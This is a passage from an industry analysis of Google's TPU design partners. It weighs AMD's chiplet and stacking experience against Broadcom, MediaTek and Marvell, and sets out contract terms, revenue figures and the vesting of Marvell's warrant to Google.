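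Memory and heat are further problems. Each copy of a test program needs memory, and a server may run hundreds of copies at once. If the CPU cores shared the TPU's high-bandwidth memory, those copies would compete with the model for the most expensive memory in the machine. If the cores had their own cheaper memory, the package would need extra connections to reach it. At Fairwater's ratio, a TPU that drew 1,000 watts would need about 160 watts of CPUs and storage. Putting even half of that in the package would noticeably increase the heat the cooling system must remove from one small area.

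A few cores might avoid most of these difficulties. They could take over the host's routine tasks and run short, simple tools, while ordinary CPU servers kept compiling programs and running long simulations. This is probably the most sensible version of the idea, but it needs the least CPU silicon, so the cores' supplier would earn less.

### Nvidia's approach

Nvidia designs its own Arm-based CPUs, Grace and its successor Vera, to work with its GPUs. In the current generation, it mounts one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs on a single board and calls the combination a superchip. The CPU and the GPUs are in separate packages.

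Nvidia connects its Grace CPU to its GPUs with its own link, which is much faster than PCIe. The link is also coherent, which means each processor can read the other's memory directly while the hardware keeps any copies up to date. Wong and Patel explain that Nvidia designed Grace this way so that GPUs could keep conversation records in the CPU's memory when their own was full.

This weakens the case for putting CPU cores in the TPU package, because Nvidia gets much of the extra bandwidth without doing so. Nvidia can also pair a new CPU with an existing GPU, or change the number of GPUs per CPU, by redesigning the board. Google could do something similar, because it designs both the Axion CPU and the TPU and could give them a faster link without help from a CPU company. A shared package would still have lower delay, but that matters mainly for the rapid exchanges.

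Google will be able to compare the two approaches directly through A5X, Google Cloud's planned Vera Rubin service.

### Why choose AMD's CPUs?

If Google wants CPU cores in the package, they need not be AMD's. Google could use Arm cores, as it already does in Axion. Vahdat argued in April that owning both the host and the accelerator lets Google save energy in ways that are impossible when different companies design them independently. Google would lose some of that advantage with an AMD chiplet unless the two companies designed it together. MediaTek's reported ninth-generation chip, Triggerfish, would also combine host and accelerator without AMD.

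The TPU 8tx is the best available test because Google chose AMD's CPU for it despite having its own. Its host CPUs are fifth-generation EPYC chips, code-named Turin. Google is aiming the system at governments and regulated companies that need confidential computing, which protects data and model weights even while the computer is processing them.

Google has not explained why it did not use Axion. TechRadar says the reason is that Google's approved system for confidential computing runs only on x86. All the virtual machines that Google lists as supporting it use AMD or Intel processors. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypts the memory of each virtual machine. In the 8tx, it also checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it access to protected memory. AMD says Google's security experts had already examined the software on AMD's security processor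 in depth. To use Axion, Google would have had to build and test an equivalent first.

This explanation is convincing, and it means that Google may not have chosen AMD for speed. Turin dates from October 2024, and AMD has a newer CPU, Venice. TechRadar cites ServeTheHome's report that Venice's faster PCIe connection would not have helped Google, because the TPU 8t supports only the older version, and that Turin also better suited Google's schedule for testing the system in 2027.

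The 8tx gives the August rumour limited support by showing that Google is willing to use an AMD CPU with a TPU when AMD has something that Google lacks. But the EPYC processors are in their own sockets, outside the TPU package. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) refers to "custom AMD central processing unit hosts", which could mean a modified processor or a server that Google designed around a standard one. AMD's statement mentions only fifth-generation EPYC processors.

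Security could be a reason to put AMD's cores in a later TPU. Google does not control who has physical access to the TPUs that customers install in their own data centres. If the CPU and the TPU are in separate packages, an attacker could try to tap the connection between them, so the system has to encrypt the data that crosses it. The connection would be much harder to reach inside a single package. SemiAnalysis mentioned only reinforcement learning, however, so the security motive is speculative.

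Software compatibility may matter more for reinforcement learning. A model that learns to work on real software needs to run that software, and much of it exists only for x86. Wong and Patel reported in February 2026 that the leading AI companies were running out of CPUs for this training and were competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. AMD promotes x86 compatibility as a benefit of the 8tx and lists reinforcement learning among its uses (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Only AMD and Intel sell competitive x86 server processors, so Google would have very few suppliers if a customer insisted on x86 cores in the TPU package.

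Compatibility is still a weak reason to put the cores in the package. The programs that most need x86 are large, existing software that takes a long time to compile and test. They resemble the slow case in the worked example, where a separate x86 server is almost as fast as x86 cores in the package. The small simulators that would gain most from a shared package are easier to recompile for Arm.

The 8tx also shows how useful separate CPUs can be. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports Google's claim that its modular approach lets it deliver specialised systems in months instead of years. Google turned a training system into a confidential one by changing the host CPU, the network and the security features around silicon it already had. If the 8t had contained Axion cores in its package, Google would have had to design a new package to replace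 them with AMD's, or leave them idle and add EPYC processors.

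## What AMD can and cannot bring to a custom chip

AMD makes CPU chiplets, stacks chiplets and links them so that they work as one processor. Its MI300A, sold since 2023, uses all three skills to combine CPU cores and an accelerator in one package. But AMD designed that accelerator itself. It has no public record of taking another company's accelerator into production, which Broadcom does for Google.

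### CPU cores as chiplets

An EPYC server processor contains several small chiplets with CPU cores and at least one larger I/O chiplet that connects the cores to memory, network cards and each other. Patel's SemiAnalysis article *AMD* (2022) put an eight-core chiplet of that time at about 81 square millimetres, roughly a tenth of the largest chip that TSMC's equipment can print in one piece. AMD's biggest server processor now has 256 cores, according to the company's product announcement *AAI 2026* (2026).

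One or two such chiplets would be enough for the host's routine tasks in a TPU, but even off-the-shelf ones would need new engineering around them. An AMD CPU chiplet reaches memory through the I/O chiplet, so it cannot work alone. Google would have to put a matching connection on one of its own chiplets, or AMD would have to supply an I/O chiplet as well.

AMD's schedule fits a tenth-generation TPU (v10) fairly well. It plans server CPUs with its new Zen 7 cores for 2028, when TPU v10 might also arrive. AMD could offer Google those cores or the older Zen 6 cores, which it began shipping in 2026. Zen 6 would be safer, because a late CPU chiplet would delay the whole TPU.

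Google might not have to accept x86 to work with AMD. In a 2022 answer about Arm, which Patel quotes, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that customers could choose the technology in their custom chips. But Google already uses Arm cores in its Axion CPU. If it also wanted them in a TPU, AMD's appeal would be its skill at joining chiplets rather than its CPU designs.

### Stacking with SoIC

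Most packages place chiplets side by side and use solder bumps to connect them to the layer beneath. For SoIC, TSMC uses no solder and instead polishes two pieces of silicon flat, presses them together and heats them until their copper pads fuse. The pads can be much closer together than solder bumps. Reducing the spacing from 36 micrometres to 9 raises the number of connections that fit in a square millimetre from about 770 to about 12,300. More connections let the chiplets exchange more data at the same clock speed, and each bit takes less energy to send because it travels a shorter distance.

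A TPU could use SoIC to stack its matrix units on a base chiplet that holds memory and the links to other chips. CPU cores could sit on the same base, where they would exchange data with the matrix units almost as quickly as if both were on one piece of silicon.

Stacking also creates problems. Heat from the lower chiplet has to pass through the upper one to reach the cooler. The bond is permanent, so one bad chiplet ruins the stack unless the manufacturer finds it before bonding. AMD has worked on these problems for years. In 2022 it began selling processors with extra cache, a small fast memory, bonded on top of the CPU cores. AMD's annual report for 2025 lists desktop processors with a second generation of this technology, which puts the cache underneath so that the hot cores are next to the cooler.

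SoIC belongs to TSMC, so Google's other partners can buy it too. AMD's advantage is its experience designing chips for SoIC, which could save Google time. That advantage will shrink as other companies ship their own stacked chips.

### Infinity Fabric

Infinity Fabric is AMD's system of links between chiplets. It is coherent, like the link between Nvidia's Grace CPU and its GPUs. For example, if the accelerator writes a new value to memory, the hardware discards the old copy in a CPU core's cache, so programmers do not have to write code to do it.

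Patel called these links the most critical part of AMD and thought they would decide whether it won custom-chip deals. AMD was then preparing to support UCIe, an open standard for connecting chiplets from different companies, so that customers could put their own chiplets beside AMD's. Customers could connect them using AMD's own protocol for the shortest delay or an industry standard such as CXL. Su said customers wanted to add their own "secret sauce" without rebuilding the general-purpose parts of a chip.

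This is close to what a TPU with AMD's CPU cores would require, but it was a plan in 2022. In its annual report, AMD now promotes a "custom-ready chiplet platform" and calls itself a leader in custom silicon. No publicly known AMD product contains a hyperscaler's own accelerator chiplet, so the claim is based on AMD's work with its own chiplets.

Coherence would also help a TPU less than it would a GPU. A GPU's caches copy data automatically, whereas a TPU's compiler largely schedules in advance what the chip loads into its own memory and when, so there are fewer automatic copies to keep consistent. Coherent links would help most if the CPU cores often read or changed data in the TPU's high-bandwidth memory, such as conversation records.

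### The MI300A

Of the products AMD has shipped, the MI300A is the closest to a TPU with built-in CPU cores. It launched in December 2023 and has 13 chiplets and eight stacks of HBM.

| Part | Number | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| GPU chiplets | 6 | 228 compute units |
| CPU chiplets | 3 | 24 Zen 4 cores |
| Base chiplets | 4 | Memory controllers, 256 megabytes of cache and links to other chips |
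| HBM stacks | 8 | 128 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes a second |

AMD uses SoIC to bond the nine GPU and CPU chiplets on top of the four base chiplets. The base chiplets and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a large sheet of silicon whose wires connect them. Every CPU core and GPU unit can reach all eight memory stacks through the base chiplets.

In an ordinary GPU server, the CPU and the GPU have separate memories. A program that uses both goes through four steps:

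1. The CPU prepares the data in its own memory.
2. The server copies the data to the GPU's memory.
3. The GPU does the calculation.
4. The server copies the result back.

The MI300A's CPU and GPU share one memory, so the chip can skip the two copying steps. The CPU passes the GPU the address of the data instead. A 10-gigabyte conversation record, which takes about 156 milliseconds to cross a PCIe link, can stay where it is. At full bandwidth, the GPU chiplets can read all of it in about 2 milliseconds.

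The chip's main use is scientific computing. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 40,000 of them and became the world's fastest in November 2024. The laboratory uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Scientific programs often switch between steps that suit a CPU and steps that suit a GPU. The more often they switch, the more they gain from having the CPU and GPU share memory.

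AI companies mostly bought a related chip, the MI300X. AMD made it by replacing the three CPU chiplets with two more GPU chiplets and raising the memory to 192 gigabytes. The change shows how easily AMD can rearrange its chiplets. It also suggests that AI customers at the time preferred extra computing power and memory to CPU cores in the package. AMD still packages GPUs and CPUs separately in Helios, its current AI rack, which has 72 GPUs and 18 EPYC processors.

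Before the launch, Patel predicted that the MI300 would perform much better in one chip or one server than Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which sends data between a CPU and a GPU in separate packages. But Patel also expected the MI300 to cost more and have much less total memory, and thought Nvidia would probably be ahead on jobs that needed dozens or hundreds of servers. A TPU with built-in CPU cores would have the same cost and memory problems, but scaling across many servers would be less of a problem because Google designs its own network for connecting TPUs.

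To turn the MI300A into a TPU, AMD would have to replace its GPU chiplets with Google's and give the base chiplets the links that join thousands of TPUs in a pod. Google's chiplets would need copper pads in the same positions as those on the base chiplets, a compatible power supply and the same protocol. AMD would probably have to design new base chiplets, which would require another tape-out and use up much of the saving from existing parts. Even so, the MI300A shows that AMD can design such a package and get it manufactured.

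### Game-console chips

AMD has been building chips for single customers since at least 2013, when Sony and Microsoft released consoles with its processors. The chips in their current consoles combine eight AMD CPU cores with AMD graphics on one piece of silicon. Each console maker chooses how much graphics hardware and memory to include and adds its own circuits. Sony's PlayStation 5 chip, for instance, has a unit that decompresses game data as it arrives from storage. AMD calls these chips semi-custom because their main processors come from its existing designs.

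The companies keep their contracts confidential, but AMD's annual report shows that its semi-custom business sells both development services and finished chips. The customer usually pays engineering fees and then a price for each chip, much as it would with a full design partner on a TPU, but it starts from AMD's architecture instead of its own.

Making chips for game consoles has given AMD useful experience. It has fitted customers' circuits into its chips, delivered those chips by the tens of millions and worked for two direct competitors at once. Google would care about AMD's experience with competing customers because it would have to show AMD its plans.

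Console revenue has fallen sharply. AMD reports it together with sales of graphics cards for PCs, so the figures below overstate console revenue.

| Period | Gaming revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion | Up 181% |
| Full year 2025 | $3.9 billion | Up 51% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $779 million | Down 31% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $773 million | Down 40% |

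CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs* linked the 2025 rise to Microsoft's and Sony's consoles and to graphics cards. AMD blamed the fall in the second quarter of 2026 on lower semi-custom revenue. For the third quarter, it blamed both semi-custom chips and graphics, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). The current consoles came out in 2020, and sales normally decline as a console ages.

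Gaming made up about 14% of AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and about 6% a year later, partly because data-centre sales nearly doubled. All custom work carries the risk of such a decline, because the supplier's sales depend on how long someone else's product keeps selling. The fall in gaming's share may give AMD a reason to look for new custom-chip customers. AMD's engineers finished most of their work on the current consoles years ago, so the fall is not evidence that they are idle now.

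### Meta's custom GPU

In February 2026 AMD and Meta announced an agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over five years. Meta has firmly committed only to the first gigawatt. The deployment starts with a version of AMD's MI450 that the two companies developed for Meta's workloads.

Su said on AMD's conference call about the agreement that AMD and Meta began with the workloads Meta expected to run most, then looked for the combination of AMD's chiplets that would suit them best. They also adapted the circuit boards and the wider system. Su said at least 95% of the software work would carry over to AMD's other customers, and she expected AMD to make more customised GPUs for workloads that are large enough.

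AMD's chip for Meta is only partly custom. Su told analysts that AMD was not making a "full ASIC", which would usually take much longer. Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, called it another variant of the MI450 that needed no additional tape-out and very little extra operating expense. Without a new tape-out, any circuits for Meta alone must already have been in the MI450's chiplets. The differences must come mostly from which chiplets AMD uses, how it configures them and what surrounds them.

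AMD planned to start production shipments in the second half of 2026. Su told analysts in November that Meta was among the customers running their first Helios racks (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The article mentions the standard MI455X but not Meta's version, so those racks may not contain the custom chip.

AMD had already adapted server chiplets for Microsoft. The Azure HBv5 cloud service, announced in 2024, runs on an EPYC processor with HBM that AMD makes only for Microsoft. The table compares AMD's two main custom products with two roles it might have on a TPU.

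| Chip | Who designs the main processor | What the customer gets | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation and Xbox chips | AMD | Its own mix of AMD parts, plus some circuits of its own | Yes |
| Meta's MI450-based GPU | AMD | A combination of existing chiplets that suits its workloads | No |
| TPU with an AMD CPU chiplet | Google | CPU cores in the TPU's package | At least the connections around the chiplet |
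| TPU with AMD as full design partner | Google | A finished chip with Google's architecture | Yes |

SemiAnalysis is correct, under a strict definition, that a TPU would be AMD's "first real involvement" in a custom AI ASIC. AMD's console chips are custom but are not AI accelerators. The best counterexample is Meta's GPU, an AI accelerator for one customer, but Su ruled out calling it a full ASIC. Her statement is strong evidence because she was answering an analyst who asked how custom the chip was, and AMD had a strong incentive to emphasize the customization.

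AMD has also supplied processors that work alongside other companies' custom chips, such as Google's TPU 8tx. According to Kovar, OpenAI chose EPYC processors as the hosts for its first custom accelerators. These CPUs have their own packages, and AMD did not have to design any part of the accelerators to win the orders.

SemiAnalysis's phrase could still exaggerate what is new about the TPU project. If AMD supplied only a standard CPU chiplet, it would have contributed to a custom AI chip without doing much custom design. AMD might then have done more work with Meta on Meta's GPU than with Google on the TPU.

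### The purchase of Taalas

On 6 August 2026, eight days before the TPU rumour began to spread, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas, a Canadian company that makes specialised inference chips (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to about $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met.

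Most AI chips read a model's weights from memory each time they use them, but Taalas builds the weights into the chip, which saves the time and energy needed to fetch them. Its HC1 chip stores all of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in read-only memory fixed during manufacturing. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* gives Taalas's own figures of roughly 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for one user, at around 200 watts. However, running a different model requires a different chip, although Futurum puts the time from model to chip design at two months.

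A TPU is almost the opposite of Taalas's chip, because Google can load a new model into a TPU at any time. Taalas's approach would suit reinforcement learning especially badly, because the training repeatedly changes the model's weights and a chip cannot change weights built into it at the factory.

The engineers could be more useful to a TPU project than the technology. They have taken a specialised AI chip from idea to silicon, and Futurum notes that the acquired company's founders include former AMD architects. However, AMD plans to add the technology to its own accelerators and combine it with Instinct GPUs, and SiliconANGLE reported that the team would join the AI group under Vamsi Boppana, a senior vice president. AMD did not mention designing chips for other companies in its announcement. The purchase makes sense as a way to improve AMD's own inference products, so it adds nothing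 to the evidence that AMD is working with Google.

### Gaps as a design partner

How much AMD's inexperience matters depends on what Google wants from it. If Google wants chiplets, AMD would mostly be doing work it already does for its own processors. AMD also has some experience licensing its designs. In 2016 it licensed its first Zen CPU design to a joint venture in China, and Samsung has used AMD graphics designs in phone chips. Licensing x86 cores to Google might be harder than selling it finished chiplets, because AMD's rights to x86 depend partly on a patent agreement with Intel.

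A full design partner would have to check and lay out someone else's accelerator on Google's schedule. AMD has worked with customers' circuits on console chips and has laid out very large AI chips for its Instinct line, but it has not publicly done both in the same project. Broadcom, by contrast, has worked on several generations of TPUs. AMD's annual report puts semi-custom chips and development services in the Client and Gaming segment, not Data Center, which reflects where its custom experience lies.

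The evidence of a gap in high-speed links is weaker. TPUs need SerDes circuits to exchange data with each other, and Broadcom and Marvell offer these in their custom-chip platforms. In 2022 Patel wrote that AMD could not extend Infinity Fabric across many servers as Nvidia could with its own links. That criticism is now at least partly out of date, because Helios connects 72 GPUs with AMD's own networking. But a TPU 8t pod contains 9,600 chips, so Helios does not prove that AMD could provide the links for one.

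AMD warns investors in its announcements, as is standard, that it relies on other companies' IP to design new products. The warning does not mention SerDes, and nearly every chip company buys some IP. If AMD's links proved unsuitable, Google could use another partner's and still buy CPU chiplets from AMD.

AMD does not disclose how many engineers it could assign to a customer like Google. Its research and development spending reached $2.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, so it can afford to hire. But AMD already plans to release its MI600 GPUs and Zen 7 server CPUs in 2028, and to combine them in a rack called Helios 600. A full TPU design would need many experienced engineers while AMD was finishing those products, far more than a chiplet that AMD was already making for its own servers.

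## Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell as Google's chip partners

If the August report is right, AMD is joining three companies that already design chips for Google. Broadcom was the only TPU design partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, and Broadcom still has the largest known contract. Marvell agreed in July 2026 to develop chips that work alongside TPUs. MediaTek probably has the most to lose if AMD joins, because it is reportedly designing a TPU with CPU cores in the package.

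### Broadcom

In April 2026 Broadcom told US regulators that it had made two agreements with Google. Under a Long Term Agreement, it will develop and supply future generations of TPUs. Under a Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (Reuters, 2026) applied the 2031 date to both agreements, as SiliconANGLE did later. In Broadcom's wording, the date follows the description of the rack components, so it may not cover the TPU work. "Up to" also allows for an earlier end.

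The companies did not disclose the financial terms. The agreements clearly leave Google free to hire other companies, since it signed with Marvell less than four months later.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave more detail on a 2 September earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He said Broadcom had delivered large numbers of seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs to Google and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i. He expected the Google agreement to bring in tens of billions of dollars a year from TPUs over the next several years, and said Broadcom was already developing TPUs to meet demand in 2028 and 2029.

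| Broadcom's fiscal period | AI chip revenue |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.7 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | $21.7 billion |
| Full year 2026 (forecast) | $58 billion |
| Full year 2027 (forecast) | About $115 billion |
| Full year 2028 (forecast) | About $230 billion |

These figures include networking chips. Custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, made up 73% of AI revenue in the third quarter, or about $12.2 billion. Broadcom did not say how much of that came from Google, which is one of its six XPU customers, along with OpenAI and Meta.

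Google is also no longer the only company that buys TPUs from Broadcom. Tan said Anthropic would become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027, when it plans to install 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i chips. On the call, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, worked out that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's order would be worth $55 billion to $60 billion, about half of Broadcom's AI revenue forecast for the year. Tan warned that data centres may not be ready in time for all the chips customers want, which could delay some of that revenue.

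*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Anthropic's earlier commitment at more than a million Ironwood chips. Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of them directly and renting the rest through Google Cloud.

Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in the third quarter. Its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, first gave the figure as 76% and corrected it later in the call. The margin on TPUs is probably lower, since Thuener said custom accelerators, with their growing memory content, were reducing the company's overall margin.

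### MediaTek

MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips, worked on one of the two main eighth-generation TPUs, but sources disagree on which. Tom's Hardware attributed the training chip, the 8t, to Broadcom and the inference chip, the 8i, to MediaTek. Tan, however, told investors that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier.

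Tan is more likely to be right. He was talking about his own company's product, named the 8i several times, and described it as an inference chip with more memory than Ironwood, which fits Google's description.

If so, Google gave a new partner its main training chip, which further weakens Tom's Hardware's argument that Google would want AMD only for an unusual hybrid. It also means AMD and MediaTek already contribute to the same system, because the TPU 8tx combines the 8t's silicon with AMD's EPYC processors.

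Tan presented the 8t's later arrival as a sign of how hard these chips are to develop. He has an interest in making MediaTek look slow, and the two chips have different designs. The 8t may also have arrived later because Google changed its requirements or because parts were scarce.

Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* describes MediaTek as a supplier of cost-optimised TPUs. If MediaTek did work on the 8t, "cost-optimised" describes the price Google pays better than it describes the chip, because the 8t has the higher peak computing power of the two chips. The length of MediaTek's contract and its revenue from TPUs remain unclear.

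### Marvell

Marvell's agreement mainly concerns the chips around the TPU. In Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US regulators, the company said it had signed a commercial agreement with Google on 29 July. It listed five kinds of product:

- AI inference accelerators
- storage controllers, which manage the drives that hold data and saved models
- network interface controllers, which connect servers to the data-centre network
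- memory interface controllers, which connect processors to extra memory
- near-memory compute, which places processing circuits beside the memory so that data travels a shorter distance

The inference accelerators could do some of the same work as a TPU. LaPedus wrote that the deal may include a Google chip called a language processing unit. Futurum suggested that Marvell might suit Frozen v2, a reported Google project to build the structure of its Gemini models into silicon but keep their weights changeable. According to reports that Futurum cites, Google's engineers expect Frozen v2 to produce six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. Google is aiming for 2028 and would make fewer of these chips than TPUs. Marvell's part in either project is speculation.

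On an earnings call on 27 August, an analyst asked Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, about the five products' shares of revenue, but he declined to single out any of them. According to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026), Murphy also said that the warrant agreement covers projects Marvell won over the past several years, newer wins and possible future work. Marvell would therefore have received some of the revenue without the new agreement.

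Marvell's custom-chip business is still much smaller than Broadcom's. It brought in $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in early 2026, according to *Marvell Technology — Q1 FY27 Earnings Preview*. Broadcom sold about eight times that amount in custom accelerators in a single quarter. Marvell expected its custom-chip revenue to grow more than 20% in fiscal 2027 and at least double the year after, which implies about $3.6 billion or more in fiscal 2028.

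Murphy said those forecasts already included Google's orders, and that the agreement would have its main effect from fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Marvell was already aiming for more than $10 billion in custom revenue that year. At its investor day in October, it targeted $70 billion to $90 billion in total revenue for fiscal 2031, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Investor Update summary*. In August it had expected about $12 billion for fiscal 2027.

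### How the Marvell warrant works

Marvell issued Google a warrant, which gives Google the right to buy up to 58,970,907 new Marvell shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each until 18 August 2033. If Google bought them all, it would pay Marvell about $12.2 billion. That figure doesn't measure the value of the chip orders.

Google can buy the shares only as they vest, that is, as it earns the right to them:

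1. In the first year, 1,360,867 shares vest in equal quarterly instalments, whatever Google orders.
2. The other 57,610,040 shares vest in 240 equal tranches of about 240,042 shares. One tranche vests each time Marvell earns another $500 million from the custom chips that the agreement covers.
3. Purchases count from Marvell's third quarter of fiscal 2027, which began in August 2026, until the end of fiscal 2033. All 240 tranches vest only if purchases reach $120 billion.

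If Google buys $10 billion of chips, it earns 20 tranches, or the right to buy about 4.8 million shares. If Marvell's shares trade at $230, Google can buy them for $23.42 less than the market price and gain about $112 million, equivalent to a 1.1% rebate on the chips.

The rebate depends on Marvell's share price. Futurum calculated it for $230, roughly the price just after the announcement, and for $329.88, the high reached in June. The other two rows use the same method.

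| Marvell's share price | Gain on each share | Gain on one tranche | Share of $500 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | None | None | 0% |
| $230 | $23.42 | $5.6 million | 1.1% |
| $329.88 | $123.30 | $29.6 million | 5.9% |
| $500 | $293.42 | $70.4 million | 14.1% |

Google paid nothing for the warrant and benefits if its own orders push up Marvell's share price. The warrant also gives Google a reason to order more from Marvell. If Google buys the shares, Marvell receives cash, and its other shareholders each own a smaller part of the company. The new shares would add about 6.6% to the roughly 900 million that Marvell expected to have outstanding. Futurum rounds the stake to 7%, while LaPedus gives 7.7%.

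Google has not promised to buy anything. Marvell described the purchases that count towards vesting as "discretionary", and Futurum notes that the filing contains no minimum order or promise of exclusivity. To reach $120 billion, Google would have to spend about $18.5 billion a year for six and a half years. That annual amount is slightly more than Marvell expects from all its customers in fiscal 2028. The $120 billion is therefore an upper limit and a poor basis for a forecast.

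The warrant is also too small to tie Google firmly to Marvell. If another supplier offered the same chip for 20% less, Marvell's shares would have to reach about $623 before the rebate from the warrant matched the saving.

Chip companies have used such warrants before. Marvell gave Amazon one for 4,180,683 shares, about a fourteenth as many as Google's (Marvell, 2024). In October 2025, according to Futurum, AMD granted OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million of its shares. The warrants vest as OpenAI installs 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD could make Google a similar offer, though nobody has reported one.

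Murphy told analysts that Marvell had to disclose the Google agreement because of the size of the warrant, and that Marvell keeps some other partnerships private. AMD could also have a TPU contract it hasn't announced, so the lack of an AMD filing is only weak evidence against the August report.

### Why Google uses several partners

A second partner can lower the price Google pays for each TPU. In a hypothetical example, if a TPU costs $5,000 to make, a partner with a 60% gross margin charges $12,500 for it and a partner with a 50% margin charges $10,000, which saves Google $2,500 a chip. If the second partner adds $500 million in engineering costs, Google recovers them after 200,000 chips. That volume is realistic, since Anthropic alone has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips.

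Google may save money even on the chips it keeps buying from Broadcom. Once MediaTek has delivered a TPU, Google can credibly threaten to give MediaTek the next one, and Broadcom has to consider that when setting its price. The threat works best before a design begins, because moving a half-finished chip to another company would waste months of work.

Capacity is probably just as important. Tan said customers wanted more chips than Broadcom had planned for, and named advanced wafers, HBM and substrates (the boards that chips sit on inside a package) as limits on its supply. Broadcom will open its own substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027. Google also shares Broadcom's engineers with OpenAI, which has two more generations of chips in development there, and with Meta, which is due to receive three generations by the end of 2027.

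Adding partners helps Google more with design than with manufacturing. TSMC makes the TPUs whichever partner Google uses, so hiring MediaTek or AMD does not add factory capacity. A new partner may give Google access to wafers, packaging and memory it has already reserved, but that would leave less for the partner's other products. AMD would have to choose between using scarce capacity for a TPU and using it for its own chips.

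Some partners also have skills that Google would take years to develop. Futurum argues that Marvell won its contract because it already had working storage controllers and memory products of the kind Google needed. Murphy said several hyperscalers were using Marvell's chips for CXL, an industry standard for connecting processors to extra memory, partly because memory was scarce. AMD's experience with CPU chiplets and stacking could attract Google for the same reason.

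Using two partners also protects Google against delays. The 8i reached production before the 8t, according to Tan, and it can substitute for the 8t if necessary. If one company had been responsible for both, a problem with its design blocks could have delayed the entire generation.

### What several partners cost Google

The main cost of using two partners is repeated engineering. Two TPUs from one partner can share SerDes links, memory controllers and test methods. If they come from two partners, each company has to supply and test its own versions, and Google pays for at least part of that work. Google's engineers also have to review two sets of designs and explain their plans twice.

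Integration gets harder when several companies supply parts of one system. If a TPU loses data on its way to a storage drive, the fault could be in Broadcom's networking, Marvell's controller or Google's software. Each supplier will test its own part and may find nothing wrong, so Google has to find the cause and decide who pays for the repair. A CPU chiplet from AMD would create the same problem inside the package, where engineers cannot simply swap a faulty part.

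Splitting orders may also weaken Google's position with each supplier. A partner that expects to sell two million chips can offer a lower price than one that expects to sell 500,000, and has more reason to assign its best engineers to Google's chips.

Google also has to reveal its plans to companies that work for its competitors. Broadcom designs chips for OpenAI and Meta, and Futurum reports that Marvell works on Amazon's and Microsoft's AI chips. Contracts can forbid a supplier from passing on a customer's designs, but engineers still learn which approaches work. AMD would be a more awkward partner because it sells AI chips that compete directly with the TPU.

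### What Broadcom and Marvell say about competition

Tan told investors that Broadcom's advantages were "very deep moats for any competitor to cross". He listed its SerDes links, connections between chips, work with HBM and on-chip memory, and packaging. Above all, he said, Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, without redoing the silicon.

MediaTek's experience gives Tan's claim mixed support. Google gave MediaTek a main TPU despite the advantages Tan lists. But if work on the 8t did start first and the chip arrived second, Broadcom's speed is a real advantage, and Google would have to consider it before giving a whole TPU to a newcomer such as AMD. Tan's list is less relevant if AMD supplies only CPU cores, because Broadcom's SerDes and HBM circuits could stay in the chip beside them.

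Murphy said the Google agreement validated "XPU attach", Marvell's name for the chips that support an accelerator, and that Marvell had defined the category. Murphy also argued that customers want a supplier that can handle the whole link between accelerators, and that companies with only one part of it will struggle.

Marvell's deal with Google puts it in competition with Broadcom more than with AMD. Broadcom's agreement with Google includes networking components and Marvell's includes network interface controllers, so their products may overlap in the same racks. SiliconANGLE said the Marvell deal's effect on Broadcom was unclear. Broadcom CEO Hock Tan still forecast that the company's AI networking revenue would grow as fast as its accelerator revenue over the next few years.

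### Partners for the ninth and tenth generations

Google has not named its partners for the next two generations. The evidence for each varies widely in quality.

| TPU | Partner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8i | Broadcom | Tan's statement to investors; Tom's Hardware reported MediaTek |
| 8t | MediaTek | Tan's statement to investors; Tom's Hardware reported Broadcom |
| Ninth generation, "Triggerfish" | MediaTek | Mujtaba's report of June 2026 |
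| Ninth generation, other chips | Probably Broadcom | Its agreement to supply future TPUs |
| Tenth generation, one project | AMD | Market chatter passed on by SemiAnalysis |
| Tenth generation, other chips | Probably Broadcom | Tan's remarks about 2028 and 2029 |

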